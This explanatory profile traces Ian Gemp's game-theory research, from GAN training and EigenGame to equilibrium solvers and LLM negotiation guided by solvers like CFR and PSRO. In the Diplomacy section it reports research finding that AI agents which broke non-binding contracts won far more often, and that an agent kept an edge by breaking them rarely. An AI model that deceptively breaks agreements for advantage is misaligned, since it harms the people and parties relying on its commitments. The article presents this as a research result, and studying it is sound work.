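# Ian Gemp: from a UMass Amherst PhD to game theory research at Google DeepMind

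## Who is Ian Gemp, and what did their doctoral work study?

Ian Gemp is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Gemp works on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of everyone involved. Gemp designs algorithms that find the stable outcomes of these situations, and rewrites machine learning problems as games so that such algorithms can solve them.

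Ian Gemp earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mechanical engineering and applied mathematics from Northwestern University (2011), then a master's and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to *Ian Gemp*, a speaker's biography on the conference-talk site Underline. Sridhar Mahadevan of the university's Autonomous Learning Laboratory supervised the doctorate. In a 2014 talk, *Rethinking Machine Learning in the 21st Century*, whose abstract Microsoft published, Mahadevan listed Gemp among the laboratory's students and argued that machine learning had to move "from optimization to equilibration", that is, from a single learner in a benign world to one that also contains competitors.

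Gemp's dissertation took up that phrase. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ian M. Gemp* lists it as *From Optimization to Equilibration: Understanding an Emerging Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* and dates it to 2019. Underline dates the doctorate to 2018. The 2019 date is probably better because that entry describes the dissertation itself, and Gemp may have finished some months before the university conferred the degree.

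Gemp moved to DeepMind after the doctorate and by 2020. ML Anthology's publication list, *Gemp, Ian*, has a 2019 workshop paper on topic models with Ramesh Nallapati and others, then a 2020 paper on the board game Diplomacy with a large DeepMind group. Gemp is now a Staff Research Scientist on DeepMind's Game Theory team. They have worked in London, though *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemp at a New York address.

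### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player who always does the same thing is easy to beat in many games, so theorists let players randomise with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own.

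Exploitability measures how much players could gain by deviating from their current strategies. For example, Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Ann plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while Ben picks among the three with equal odds. Both average zero. Ben could gain an average of 1/4 per round by always playing paper, which beats Ann's rock half the time and loses to her scissors a quarter of the time. Ann can't gain by changing her strategy, because every move averages zero against Ben. Adding the two players' possible gains gives an exploitability of 1/4. It is zero only when both players randomise evenly, which is this game's one Nash equilibrium.

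In their doctoral work, Gemp mainly studied games in which a strategy is a list of real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Each player adjusts their own numbers a little at a time.

### Why gradient descent can fail in a game

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a machine-learning model, computes the slope of an objective, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. With one objective, every sufficiently small step lowers its value until the slope is zero, so that value measures progress. This measure is lost when two learners each have their own objective, because a step by one also changes the slope for the other, and there may be no single quantity that both are lowering.

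In the smallest example, one player chooses x to make xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because if either number differs from zero, the other player can improve without limit. Suppose the players start at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The slope in x is y, which is 0, so x doesn't change. The slope in y is x, which is 1, so y rises by 0.1. The new point, (1, 0.1), is slightly further from the equilibrium, and the next, (0.99, 0.2), is further still.

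Gemp and Mahadevan (2018) prove in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* that a simultaneous gradient step of size ρ multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + ρ² in this game. That factor exceeds 1 for every ρ, so no schedule of step sizes, however small, brings the players closer. After a hundred steps of size 0.1, they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they began.

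To treat such cases together with ordinary optimisation, Gemp and Mahadevan used variational inequalities, a framework with a longer history in mechanics, traffic networks and economics. Stack the gradients of all the players' losses into one vector field F, and let x now stand for everybody's choices together, in a set X of permitted choices. The problem is to find x* in X with

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for all x in X.

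The players move along −F, so the condition means that no permitted move from x* goes even partly in the direction the players want to go. For an example with one objective, suppose we minimise x² for x between 1 and 2. The minimum is at x = 1, where the slope is 2 rather than 0, but every permitted move is to the right, which increases x². When there are no constraints, the condition reduces to F(x*) = 0. In the product game, F = (y, −x), which is zero only at the origin. A Nash equilibrium always satisfies the inequality. The converse needs a further condition, for instance that each player's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in that player's own variables.

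Most guarantees in this area also need F to be monotone, which means that ⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair of points x and x′. If F is the gradient of a single function, F is monotone exactly when that function is convex. The product game is monotone, but its inner product, (y − y′)(x − x′) − (x − x′)(y − y′), is always zero. Its field produces only rotation, with no inward pull, so finite steps drift outwards. In a strongly monotone field, the inner product is at least some positive constant times the squared distance between the points, and small gradient steps converge if the field is also smooth.

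The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in the 1970s, is an older remedy for rotation. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In the product game, one update moves the players from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), only about half a percent closer to the origin.

### Crossing-the-Curl

Gemp and Mahadevan's own remedy begins with a picture of a merry-go-round. A rider who keeps walking in the direction of travel never gets to the middle. A rider who walks at right angles to it gets there directly. In two or three dimensions the curl of a vector field gives its axis of rotation, and a cross product then gives a direction perpendicular to both that axis and the field, hence the name "Crossing-the-Curl". The formula that results makes sense in any number of dimensions:

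F_cc = (Jᵀ − J)F,

where J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of rates at which each component of F changes with each variable. For a single objective J is symmetric, so Jᵀ − J is zero and there is no rotation to correct. (This is also why the method usually makes sense as an addition to the ordinary gradient: on a pure optimisation problem the combination is just gradient descent.)

In the product game J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so Jᵀ − J = [[0, −2], [2, 0]], and multiplying by (y, −x) gives (2x, 2y). This is the gradient of x² + y², a bowl-shaped function with its lowest point at the solution. From (1, 0), a step of 0.1 now leads to (0.8, 0), and every later step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The paper's main text multiplies the formula by ½, which only changes the step size.

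The application was the generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading way to generate realistic images. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into synthetic data, and the discriminator scores data as real or synthetic. In the usual formulation, the generator minimises the same quantity that the discriminator maximises. Practitioners knew that this training was unstable.

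The proofs concern the Wasserstein linear-quadratic GAN, a minimal model in which the generator is a linear function of its noise and the discriminator is a quadratic function of the data. They do not cover the kind of GAN that produces images. If the data are one-dimensional, the generator has to learn only a mean and a variance. Learning the mean is exactly the product game, with x as the discriminator's linear coefficient and y as the generator's offset from the true mean, so simultaneous gradient descent diverges on this part of the model.

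Gemp and Mahadevan show that when the full model is learned at once, none of the training rules they examine, including Crossing-the-Curl, satisfies even a weak form of monotonicity, and neither does any non-trivial linear combination of F, JF and JᵀF. Their guarantee is therefore for an algorithm that learns in stages. It first learns the mean, then the variance of each dimension with a rescaled version of the correction, and then the covariances one row at a time. With noisy gradients, this procedure converges with high probability, at a rate of order N/k for N-dimensional data after k steps. They describe this as the first global convergence guarantee for any GAN.

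The experimental results were mixed. On the one-dimensional variance problem, Crossing-the-Curl cut the distance to the solution to a thousandth of its starting value in all 100 trials, after 110 steps on average. The plain gradient never did so within 100,000 steps, and extragradient did so in 40% of trials, although it ran with a fixed step size while the other methods had an adaptive solver. In four dimensions, Crossing-the-Curl lost its advantage, succeeding in 68% of trials against 70% for an existing method that adds a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. The staged procedure succeeded in 88%, and the staging itself seems responsible for much of that result. Gemp and Mahadevan also saw their analysis as explaining why large GANs benefit from normalising their data and from training in progressive steps. This is plausible, but results for a linear generator are weak evidence about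 deep networks.

They openly describe how the correction can do harm. If J = [[4, 1], [−1, 1]], the original field is strongly monotone and needs no correction. The corrected field has the Jacobian (Jᵀ − J)J = [[2, −2], [8, 2]], whose symmetric part has eigenvalues 5 and −1. The negative eigenvalue means that the corrected field is not monotone. From the point (1, −1), an ordinary step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, −0.8), which is nearer the origin, while a corrected step of the same size leads to (0.6, −1.6), which is further away. Repeated corrected steps still spiral in eventually in this case, because the eigenvalues of the corrected Jacobian, 2 ± 4i, have positive real parts, but the theorems that assume monotonicity no longer apply.

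Another, perhaps more troubling, example of theirs has J = [[−2, 1], [−1, −1]], where the correction turns an unstable point into a stable one. The negative diagonal entries mean that each player's loss is at a maximum there with respect to that player's own choice, so both would gain by leaving. The correction therefore leads the players to a point that is not an equilibrium. Gemp and Mahadevan do identify a safe class of games, which includes the product game. If F is linear apart from a constant and J commutes with its transpose, the corrected field is always monotone.

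David Balduzzi and colleagues had independently found the same rule in 2018 work on differentiable games and called it Symplectic Gradient Adjustment. Gemp and Mahadevan acknowledge this and present their contribution as the analysis of the linear-quadratic GAN. Two of Balduzzi's co-authors, Thore Graepel and Karl Tuyls, later wrote papers with Gemp.

### One generator, several discriminators

*Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016), an earlier paper, kept the gradient rule unchanged but altered the game by training one generator against several discriminators at once. It appeared at ICLR in 2017, with Durugkar and Gemp as equal first contributors.

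The reason is a weakness in the original GAN objective. Early in training, the generator's output is poor, the discriminator confidently rejects all of it, and the gradient that reaches the generator is close to zero. The usual fix was to give the generator a different objective, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. If the generator instead trains against the average of several discriminators, the gradient vanishes only when all of them reject a sample.

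The discriminators can be combined in different ways. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a survey, explains that taking the maximum trains the generator against the best discriminator at each step, while taking the mean averages their effect. Durugkar and colleagues used a softened maximum with a parameter λ, which gives the mean at λ = 0 and approaches the maximum as λ grows. In one variant, GMAN*, the generator's objective includes a small reward for raising λ, so the difficulty of the game adjusts automatically during training.

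On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training reached a steady state in about half as many iterations with five discriminators as with one. But each iteration updates five discriminators, so the total computation may not have been lower. GMAN* ranked first on MNIST by the paper's own pairwise metric, but an ordinary GAN scored higher than the versions using the plain average and the hard maximum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best version with five discriminators reached an Inception score (an automatic measure of image quality, where higher is better) of 6.00, compared with 5.74 for a single-discriminator GAN with the modified objective. The improvement is modest, since the standard deviations were nearly 0.2.

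### Reinforcement learning as a two-player game

The doctoral work also includes a problem that does not look like a game at first. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, and a basic task is to estimate how much reward a given policy (a rule for acting) will collect from each state. Temporal-difference learning does this by moving the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. It takes little computation, but it can diverge when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. In 2008 and 2009, Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed "gradient" versions that converge. However, these were not true gradient methods, because the gradient of their objective contains a product of two averages, and multiplying two quantities from the same sample gives a biased estimate of that product.

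Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning*, the online version of a 2018 journal article, remove the product by adding an opponent. Let θ be the weights of the value estimate, let A and b be averages over the data, and let M be a fixed positive definite matrix. The game is

min over θ, max over y of ⟨b − Aθ, y⟩ − ½‖y‖²_M.

For a given θ, the opponent's best reply is y = M⁻¹(b − Aθ), and substituting it back gives half the original objective, so the game has the same solution as the original problem. Neither player's gradient contains a product of averages, so one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate. Sutton's algorithms are exactly the two players' gradient steps.

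The analysis bounded the algorithms' error for a finite amount of data, whereas earlier analyses had shown only that the algorithms eventually converge. Liu and colleagues measure error by how much each player could gain by a best reply, which is exploitability for a zero-sum game. With n samples, this error falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the resulting bound on the error of the value estimate falls more slowly, in proportion to n to the power −1/4. The analysis assumes independent samples, which an agent learning from a continuous stream of experience does not have. Gemp's five coauthors had published the finite-sample analysis in 2015, and Gemp joined them for the longer article.

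They also borrowed the trial step of extragradient to build a faster algorithm, GTD2-MP. On a simulated battery-trading problem, its error was 27.9, against 77.1 for the older gradient method and 46.7 for ordinary temporal-difference learning. On a bicycle-riding task, the two gradient methods were nearly equal, at 0.0238 and 0.0244. The theory suggests that the gain varies because the trial step makes the error from the structure of the game shrink faster but doesn't change the error from noise in the samples.

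### Learning while the game goes on

Two theoretical papers studied learners that must perform well throughout learning, not only at the end. Their performance is usually measured by regret, the gap between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Online Monotone Optimization* (Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016) extended regret from convex problems to variational inequalities that may change over time, even adversarially. *Online Monotone Games* (Gemp and Mahadevan, 2017) extended the approach to monotone games, where earlier results had covered convex, "socially convex" and smooth ones.

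Gradient methods for games have since become a large field. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022) lists dozens of papers on efficient algorithms for zero-sum, monotone and other special classes of games, though theorists still believe that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. For monotone games, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves that players who observe only the costs of their own actions can converge to a Nash equilibrium while keeping their regret to the order of √T over T rounds. The regret bound holds even if the other players are adversarial, but the convergence guarantee does not.

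## How did Gemp turn learning problems into games at DeepMind?

Gemp calls algorithms for finding equilibria the "hammer" of their research and new ways of writing learning problems as games the "nail". At DeepMind they joined a game theory and multi-agent team. According to its 2022 overview, the team's projects ranged from approximating equilibria to simulating social dilemmas in virtual worlds and training simulated humanoids to coordinate. The team's broader aim was to study many agents in complex environments using deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks.

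### The nail: principal components as players

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Suppose we plot the heights and arm spans of a thousand people. Tall people usually have long arms, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component runs along the cloud and mostly measures overall size. The second runs across it at a right angle and measures how long someone's arms are for their height.

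To compute the components, we centre the data, put them in a matrix X with one row per person, and form M = XᵀX. The components are the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which is proportional to the variance in that direction. Standard methods need too much computation when X is very large. Many methods that need less find only the space that the top components span, which is enough to compress the data but not to interpret it.

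Maximising the total variance doesn't solve this, because the wrong directions can give the same total as the right ones. For M = diag(3, 1), the components are the two coordinate axes, which capture variances of 3 and 1, for a total of 4. Two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes capture 2 each, which also adds up to 4.

Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *EigenGame*, which appeared at ICLR in 2021, gave each component its own player instead. Gemp's coauthors were Brian McWilliams, Claire Vernade and Thore Graepel. Player j chooses a vector v_j of length 1 and tries to maximise

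v_jᵀMv_j − Σ_{i<j} (v_jᵀMv_i)² / (v_iᵀMv_i).

The first term is the variance that the player captures, and the sum penalizes overlap with players earlier in the order. Player 1 comes first, so it has no penalty and its goal is to find the direction of greatest variance.

With M = diag(3, 1), player 1 takes the first axis, v₁ = (1, 0). Player 2 chooses an angle θ from that axis, so v₂ = (cos θ, sin θ), which captures a variance of 3cos²θ + sin²θ. Subtracting the penalty, (3cos θ)²/3 = 3cos²θ, cancels everything player 2 could gain by copying player 1 and leaves a utility of sin²θ. This is largest at 90 degrees, where it equals 1, the second eigenvalue, so player 2 takes the second axis.

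Gemp and colleagues prove more generally that if the top k eigenvalues are positive and distinct, the top k eigenvectors are the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, apart from reversals of sign. Once the earlier players are in place, each later player's utility has this sin² shape along any path away from the best direction, so there are no lower peaks to get stuck on. The order of the players matters, since a version without it learned at most one of the 50 components in a synthetic problem.

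Players improve their vectors by gradient ascent. Each player subtracts its vector's overlap with the earlier players' vectors, multiplies what is left by M, takes a step in the resulting direction and rescales its vector to length 1. If player 2's vector starts at 45 degrees in the example, one step of size 0.1 moves it to about 50 degrees.

A player needs only the data and the current vectors of the players above it, so each player can run on its own processor and all of them can learn at once, broadcasting their vectors as they go. Most competing methods need a central step that repeatedly forces all the vectors to be perpendicular. The convergence proof in *EigenGame* covers only a slower version that learns the components one after another from the full dataset, and its bound on the number of steps for k components grows with the square of (k − 1)!. For 32 components that square has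 more than 60 digits, so the proof can't explain why the method is fast in practice. The informal argument for learning in parallel is that as the earlier players settle down, the later ones face an almost fixed problem.

The large test used ResNet-200, a neural network that classifies photographs. The team recorded about 20 million internal activations for each of roughly 1.2 million ImageNet images, producing a 195-terabyte matrix, too big to hold in memory. Computing the top 32 components took about nine hours on 32 of Google's TPUv3 chips. Gemp and colleagues cite earlier work that found six components of 2,300-dimensional network outputs. The first ResNet-200 component had little weight in the network's earliest layers and more in the later ones, while several others looked like edge detectors. These patterns are plausible for such a network but don't show how accurate the components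 are.

Results were less one-sided on the smaller tests, where the right answer was available. Oja's algorithm, a standard method that uses the central step, did better on synthetic problems that required finding every component. On the MNIST digits, the two were competitive when each update used 1,024 images, but EigenGame fell behind with smaller batches. Its penalty contains a ratio of two averages over the data, and a ratio estimated from a small batch is wrong on average.

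A 2022 sequel removed this bias by replacing the ratio Mv_i/(v_iᵀMv_i) in the update with v_i, since the two are equal when v_i is exactly an eigenvector. This made the estimates correct on average and let several machines share one player's work by splitting the data.

*The Symmetric Generalized Eigenvalue Problem as a Nash Equilibrium* (Gemp, Chen and McWilliams, 2022) extended the game to equations of the form Av = λBv. Gemp and Charlie Chen contributed equally to this second sequel, which appeared at ICLR in 2023. PCA is the case in which B is the identity matrix. Other choices give canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of measurements, such as gene activity and medical images from the same patients. The general problem brings back awkward denominators, which the algorithm handles by keeping a running average of Bv for each player.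 This doubles the number of variables, but the computation per step falls from the order of d²k to dk, where d is the number of dimensions. The team used the method to compare neural networks on activations 1,000 times larger than in earlier work.

The second sequel also proves that players who all update at once converge in the long run if they use the full dataset. Gemp's doctoral work had shown how simultaneous gradient steps can spiral away from an equilibrium. In this game, the steps can't spiral away indefinitely, because player 1 depends on no other player, player 2 depends only on player 1, and so on.

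### The hammer: finding equilibria from samples

Most games have no such order. Equilibria are generally hard to compute, and a large game is hard even to write down. A game with four players and 66 actions each needs a table of about 76 million payoffs. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) tried seven solvers from Gambit, a well-known software library, on a four-player version of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. Only one solver, a brute-force search for equilibria in which no player randomises, found anything within an hour.

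Training neural networks also involves optimisation problems that are intractable in the worst case, yet stochastic gradient descent often solves them using a small random sample of the data at each step. In work published at ICLR in 2024, Gemp, Luke Marris and Georgios Piliouras wanted to find equilibria in the same way. They needed a loss that is small near an equilibrium and that they could estimate without bias from a few samples. Exploitability doesn't meet the second requirement because it contains a maximum. If we estimate each action's payoff from samples and take the highest, we tend to pick an action whose payoff we overestimated.

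Their loss uses the gradient of each player's payoff, which lists what each of the player's actions would earn on average against the other players' current strategies. Subtracting the list's mean from every entry projects the gradient onto the directions in which a mixed strategy can move, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. The loss is the squared length of the projected gradient, summed over the players. If it is zero, each player's actions all earn that player the same amount, so nobody can gain by changing strategy.

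In matching pennies, a simple example, two players each show a coin, and Ann wins 1 from Ben if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If Ben shows heads 60% of the time, Ann earns 0.2 on average by showing heads and −0.2 by showing tails. The mean is already zero, so her part of the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If Ben shows heads half the time, both actions earn her zero on average, and her part of the loss is also zero. Under the theory, a player can gain at most √2 times the length of their projected gradient, which is 0.4 in the first case. If Ann is playing 50/50 in that case, her true gain from switching to heads is 0.2.

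Squaring the payoffs from a single sample gives a biased estimate of this loss, because the average of a square is not the square of the average. Suppose Ben plays 50/50 and we sample one of his moves. If he shows heads, Ann's payoffs are (1, −1), and if he shows tails, they are (−1, 1). The squared length is 2 either way, although the true loss is 0. To avoid this bias, we draw two independent samples, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is 2 when Ben's two moves agree and −2 when they differ, which averages to 0. When Ben plays 60/40, his moves agree 52% of the time, so the average is 2 × 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08, which is the true loss. The projection doesn't introduce bias, because it only subtracts a mean. In the game with 66 actions, one such estimate of the whole loss needs 528 payoffs instead of 76 million.

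Gemp had already encountered this problem in reinforcement learning, where they and their coauthors removed a product of averages by adding an opponent. The method here uses a second sample instead.

The basic loss misses some equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players always defect at equilibrium. Cooperating would earn less, and this difference in payoffs makes the loss positive even at the equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomising, weighted by a "temperature" τ. Every action then has a nonzero probability at equilibrium, and the loss can reach zero. The bonus depends only on the player's own strategy, so the algorithm can compute it exactly. It adds an error of at most τ times the logarithm of the number of joint actions, which is about 0.014 for two players with two actions each and τ = 0.01. Lowering τ reduces this error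 but makes the loss harder to minimise.

In tests without the bonus, stochastic gradient descent did well on a modified version of Shapley's game, which has two players and three actions. The loss for that game curves upwards in every direction around its equilibrium. In Colonel Blotto, the method reached low exploitability and then slowed near saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

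The paper does prove a high-probability guarantee of this kind for a different search method, which gradually refines a grid over all the strategies. The proof assumes that the equilibria are isolated from one another in a particular sense. The method is also slow. By my reading of the rate, even with two players and two actions each, it needs roughly 256 times as many samples to halve the part of the error that sampling reduces, and that factor rises steeply for larger games.

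The team also tried the method on an artificial game with seven players, two actions and apparently five symmetric equilibria. They found four of them with the basic loss and the fifth, in which no player randomises, with the entropy bonus.

### Preferences about long-run behaviour

Gemp also worked with Marris, Piliouras, Siqi Liu and Andreas Haupt of MIT on a broader class of games. In a Markov game, the standard model for reinforcement learning with several agents, the players move between states and collect a reward at each step. Each player's total is the sum of these rewards over time, but some goals can't be expressed as such a sum. For example, whether going to a Bach concert tonight is fair to a friend who prefers Stravinsky depends on how often the two of you have gone to hear each composer.

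*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) lets players' preferences depend on the occupancy measure, which is how often each action occurs in each state in the long run. In an ordinary Markov game, a player's utility is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a reward. A convex Markov game allows any continuous utility that is concave (dome-shaped) in the player's own frequencies. Such a utility can reward variety, or penalise straying from human behaviour, unequal treatment or unsafe habits.

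Gemp and colleagues prove that these games have equilibria, which was not obvious. The usual proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which needs each player's set of best responses to be convex, meaning that a blend of two best responses is also a best response. In a convex Markov game, this holds for frequencies but can fail for policies. The researchers show that the sets are still contractible, meaning that each can shrink continuously to a point, so a more general fixed-point theorem applies. At the resulting equilibrium, each player uses a single policy, which may randomise in each state. An algorithm can store such a policy easily and learn it much more easily than a lottery over many policies.

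To find an equilibrium, the algorithm adjusts the policies by gradient descent on an upper bound on exploitability. The bound extends an earlier projected-gradient loss, but the projection now depends on the other players' policies, so estimates from samples are no longer unbiased. The method also requires knowledge of how actions change the state, computes all players' updates centrally, and is not guaranteed to converge.

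The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember only the last round. Each earns 2/3 per round if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. The algorithm first penalized departures from a policy that economists had estimated from human subjects, then gradually removed the penalty. The final policy earned each player 0.48 per round, compared with 0.46 for the human policy. Its exploitability was 0.00014, compared with 0.47 for the human policy.

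The two policies are surprisingly similar. After a round of mutual cooperation, the algorithm's policy cooperates 83% of the time and the human policy 86%. They differ most after a player has cooperated and the other has defected, when the algorithm's policy retaliates 52% of the time and the human policy 65%. This small change in behaviour removed nearly all of the incentive to deviate, but earnings rose only slightly, to 0.48, which is still far below the 0.67 that full cooperation would bring.

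In a three-player game about paying into a shared pot, the algorithm found strategies in which players contribute more when the others do, earning a profit of 0.03 each. The other methods found only strategies in which players never contribute. When two agents had to get through a narrow doorway, the algorithm's solution was rougher, with an exploitability of about 7% of each agent's utility.

A 2024 version of the paper also tested fairness on the concert problem. Each player earns 3 at their favourite concert, 2 at the other and nothing if they go to different ones, and both lose utility if the pair attends one concert more often than the other. In all ten trials, each player chose their favourite 60% of the time. This avoids lopsided equilibria by equalising joint attendance, but the players miss each other on 52% of evenings and earn only 1.2 on average. Taking turns would be just as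 fair and would earn them 2.5.

Other researchers have since built on the framework. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) credits Gemp and colleagues with introducing it, describes its theoretical foundations as "poorly understood", and offers a new existence proof and new learning algorithms.

### Sharing rewards to lower the price of anarchy

Game theorists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a group loses through self-interest. It is the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium or, for games with losses, the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Suppose two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect, while a lone defector goes free and the other serves three. At the only equilibrium, both defect and serve four years in total. The lowest possible total is two years, so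 the price of anarchy is 2.

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020; published at AAMAS in 2022) lets agents lower the price of anarchy by changing their own incentives. Each agent keeps part of its loss, passes the rest to others, and learns to minimise the resulting mixture. This doesn't change the total loss for any given outcome. Gemp's six coauthors included Kevin McKee and David Balduzzi, who had independently found the rule behind Crossing-the-Curl.

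In the prisoners' case, suppose each passes a share s of their sentence to the other. If the other cooperates, a player's sentence is 1 for cooperating and 3s for defecting. If the other defects, it is 3 − 3s for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once s exceeds 1/3. Mutual cooperation then becomes the only equilibrium, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

The agents have to find suitable shares while still learning, without a central coordinator. Computing the true price of anarchy is intractable for most games, so each agent uses an upper bound on a local version, which considers only the short line between the group's current strategies and its next step. An agent following the gradient of this bound keeps its shares if its loss is falling fast enough and changes them otherwise. Gemp and colleagues note that this rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a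 well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In reinforcement learning, where the gradient may be unavailable, an agent tries a random change to its shares for a while and moves the opposite way if its loss rises.

Agents start out entirely selfish and incur a penalty for becoming less so. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in economics, rules out a mechanism that is always efficient, balances its budget, attracts rational participants and gives nobody a reason to deviate. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget. The evidence that agents benefit from joining comes from experiments, in which sharing improved results for individual agents as well as for the group. These included a prisoner's dilemma and a traffic network with Braess's paradox, where opening an extra road makes everyone's journey slower.

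## Can game theory make language models better negotiators?

Gemp's research on negotiation began with Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies to win but can break their promises. He co-authored two papers on the game with Yoram Bachrach, who was then at DeepMind and is now at Meta. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for the version in which players can't communicate. The agents beat the best earlier program but remained fairly exploitable. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let agents agree on contracts about their next moves, and these agents won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. When contracts were not binding, agents that broke them won almost three times as often as agents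 that never did. That advantage disappeared when most of the other agents retaliated, although an agent optimised against retaliators kept a slight edge by breaking contracts very rarely.

### How a conversation becomes a game

The Diplomacy agents exchanged proposals in a fixed formal code. Gemp, Bachrach, Marc Lanctot and six other DeepMind researchers next turned to negotiation in ordinary language. Their negotiators were large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on text and generate text in reply to a prompt. The work first appeared in February 2024 as *States as Strings as Strategies* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2024). The later version, *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024), starts from the premise that LLMs write fluently but reason inconsistently about strategy, so it leaves the strategy to an equilibrium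 solver, an algorithm that finds equilibria.

A solver needs a finite list of actions, and there are far too many possible messages to list, so each action is instead an instruction to the LLM, such as "use an assertive tone". The LLM turns the instruction into a message. The same instruction can produce different messages, so the game treats the wording as a chance event. The state is the dialogue so far plus the player's private information. The conversation ends after a set number of messages, or when an LLM classifies it as finished. Another LLM scores each player's payoff from the finished dialogue.

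In an invented example, Ann and Ben are negotiating, and each can take an assertive or a submissive tone. If both are assertive, the talks fail and both earn 0. If only one is assertive, that player earns 3 and the other earns 1. If both are submissive, they earn 2 each.

The main solver in the tests was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method developed for games with hidden information, such as poker. It plays the game against itself many times. After each round, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the player's current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. In the standard version, the player then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets.

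Suppose Ann and Ben both start out submissive and earn 2. Each would have earned 3 by being assertive, so assertiveness now has a regret of 1, and both are assertive in the second round. They earn 0. Each would have earned 1 by being submissive, so submission now has a regret of 1 too. With the regrets equal, each player chooses between the tones with equal odds in the third round. Both tones now earn 1.5 on average, so the regrets stop changing and the players keep choosing with equal odds, which is a Nash equilibrium. In a longer game, CFR does this separately at every decision point and weights each regret by how likely chance and the other players are to lead there.

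In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies CFR plays approaches a Nash equilibrium. Trading and scheduling are not zero-sum, so CFR is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could do better by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

CFR is also limited to the instructions on its list, but the policy-space response oracle (PSRO) can extend the list. It plays the current instructions against one another, records the payoffs in a table and computes an equilibrium of that table. It then samples new instructions at random, tests them against the equilibrium, adds the one with the highest payoff, and repeats. In a fruit-trading game, the researchers started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and the uninformative "any", and the first equilibrium favoured "submissive". PSRO then added "angry", "relaxed" and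 "enthusiastic". Gemp and colleagues speculate that a submissive tone worked because it drew out a sense of responsibility or fairness in the other LLM.

### What the tests found

The tests used Google's PaLM 2 models in three kinds of conversation. In scheduling, players with private preferences over the days of the week choose which days to propose, and both earn nothing if they don't agree. In fruit trading, players choose a tone, and each player's payoff is the change in the value of their basket. In debate, players choose among Aristotle's three modes of persuasion (logic, character and emotion), and an LLM scores the argument 0 or 1.

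A solver's advice helps only if the LLM follows it and the payoffs are accurate, so the team checked both. In debate, a separate model identified the instructed style in 75 of 100 messages, where guessing would get about 33. For scheduling and fruit trading, the team generated thousands of two-message dialogues with known payoffs, and the larger PaLM 2 model's scoring errors were often below 10% of the possible range. Real negotiations are longer and less tidy than these templates. The team did not check payoff accuracy in debate, because the payoff there is just an LLM's rating.

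The main test covered 200 generated games in each domain. The first column below shows how much a player gains by switching to the solver's guidance when both LLMs start unguided. The second shows how much the players could still gain by deviating when both already follow the guidance.

| Domain | Gain from switching to guidance | Left to gain by deviating from it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
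| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

In all three domains, a player gained about four times as much by adopting the guidance as players could gain by abandoning it. This is good evidence that the solver improved play within these games, but weaker evidence about negotiation in general. The second column counts only deviations to other instructions in the game, while a skilled human negotiator could write anything.

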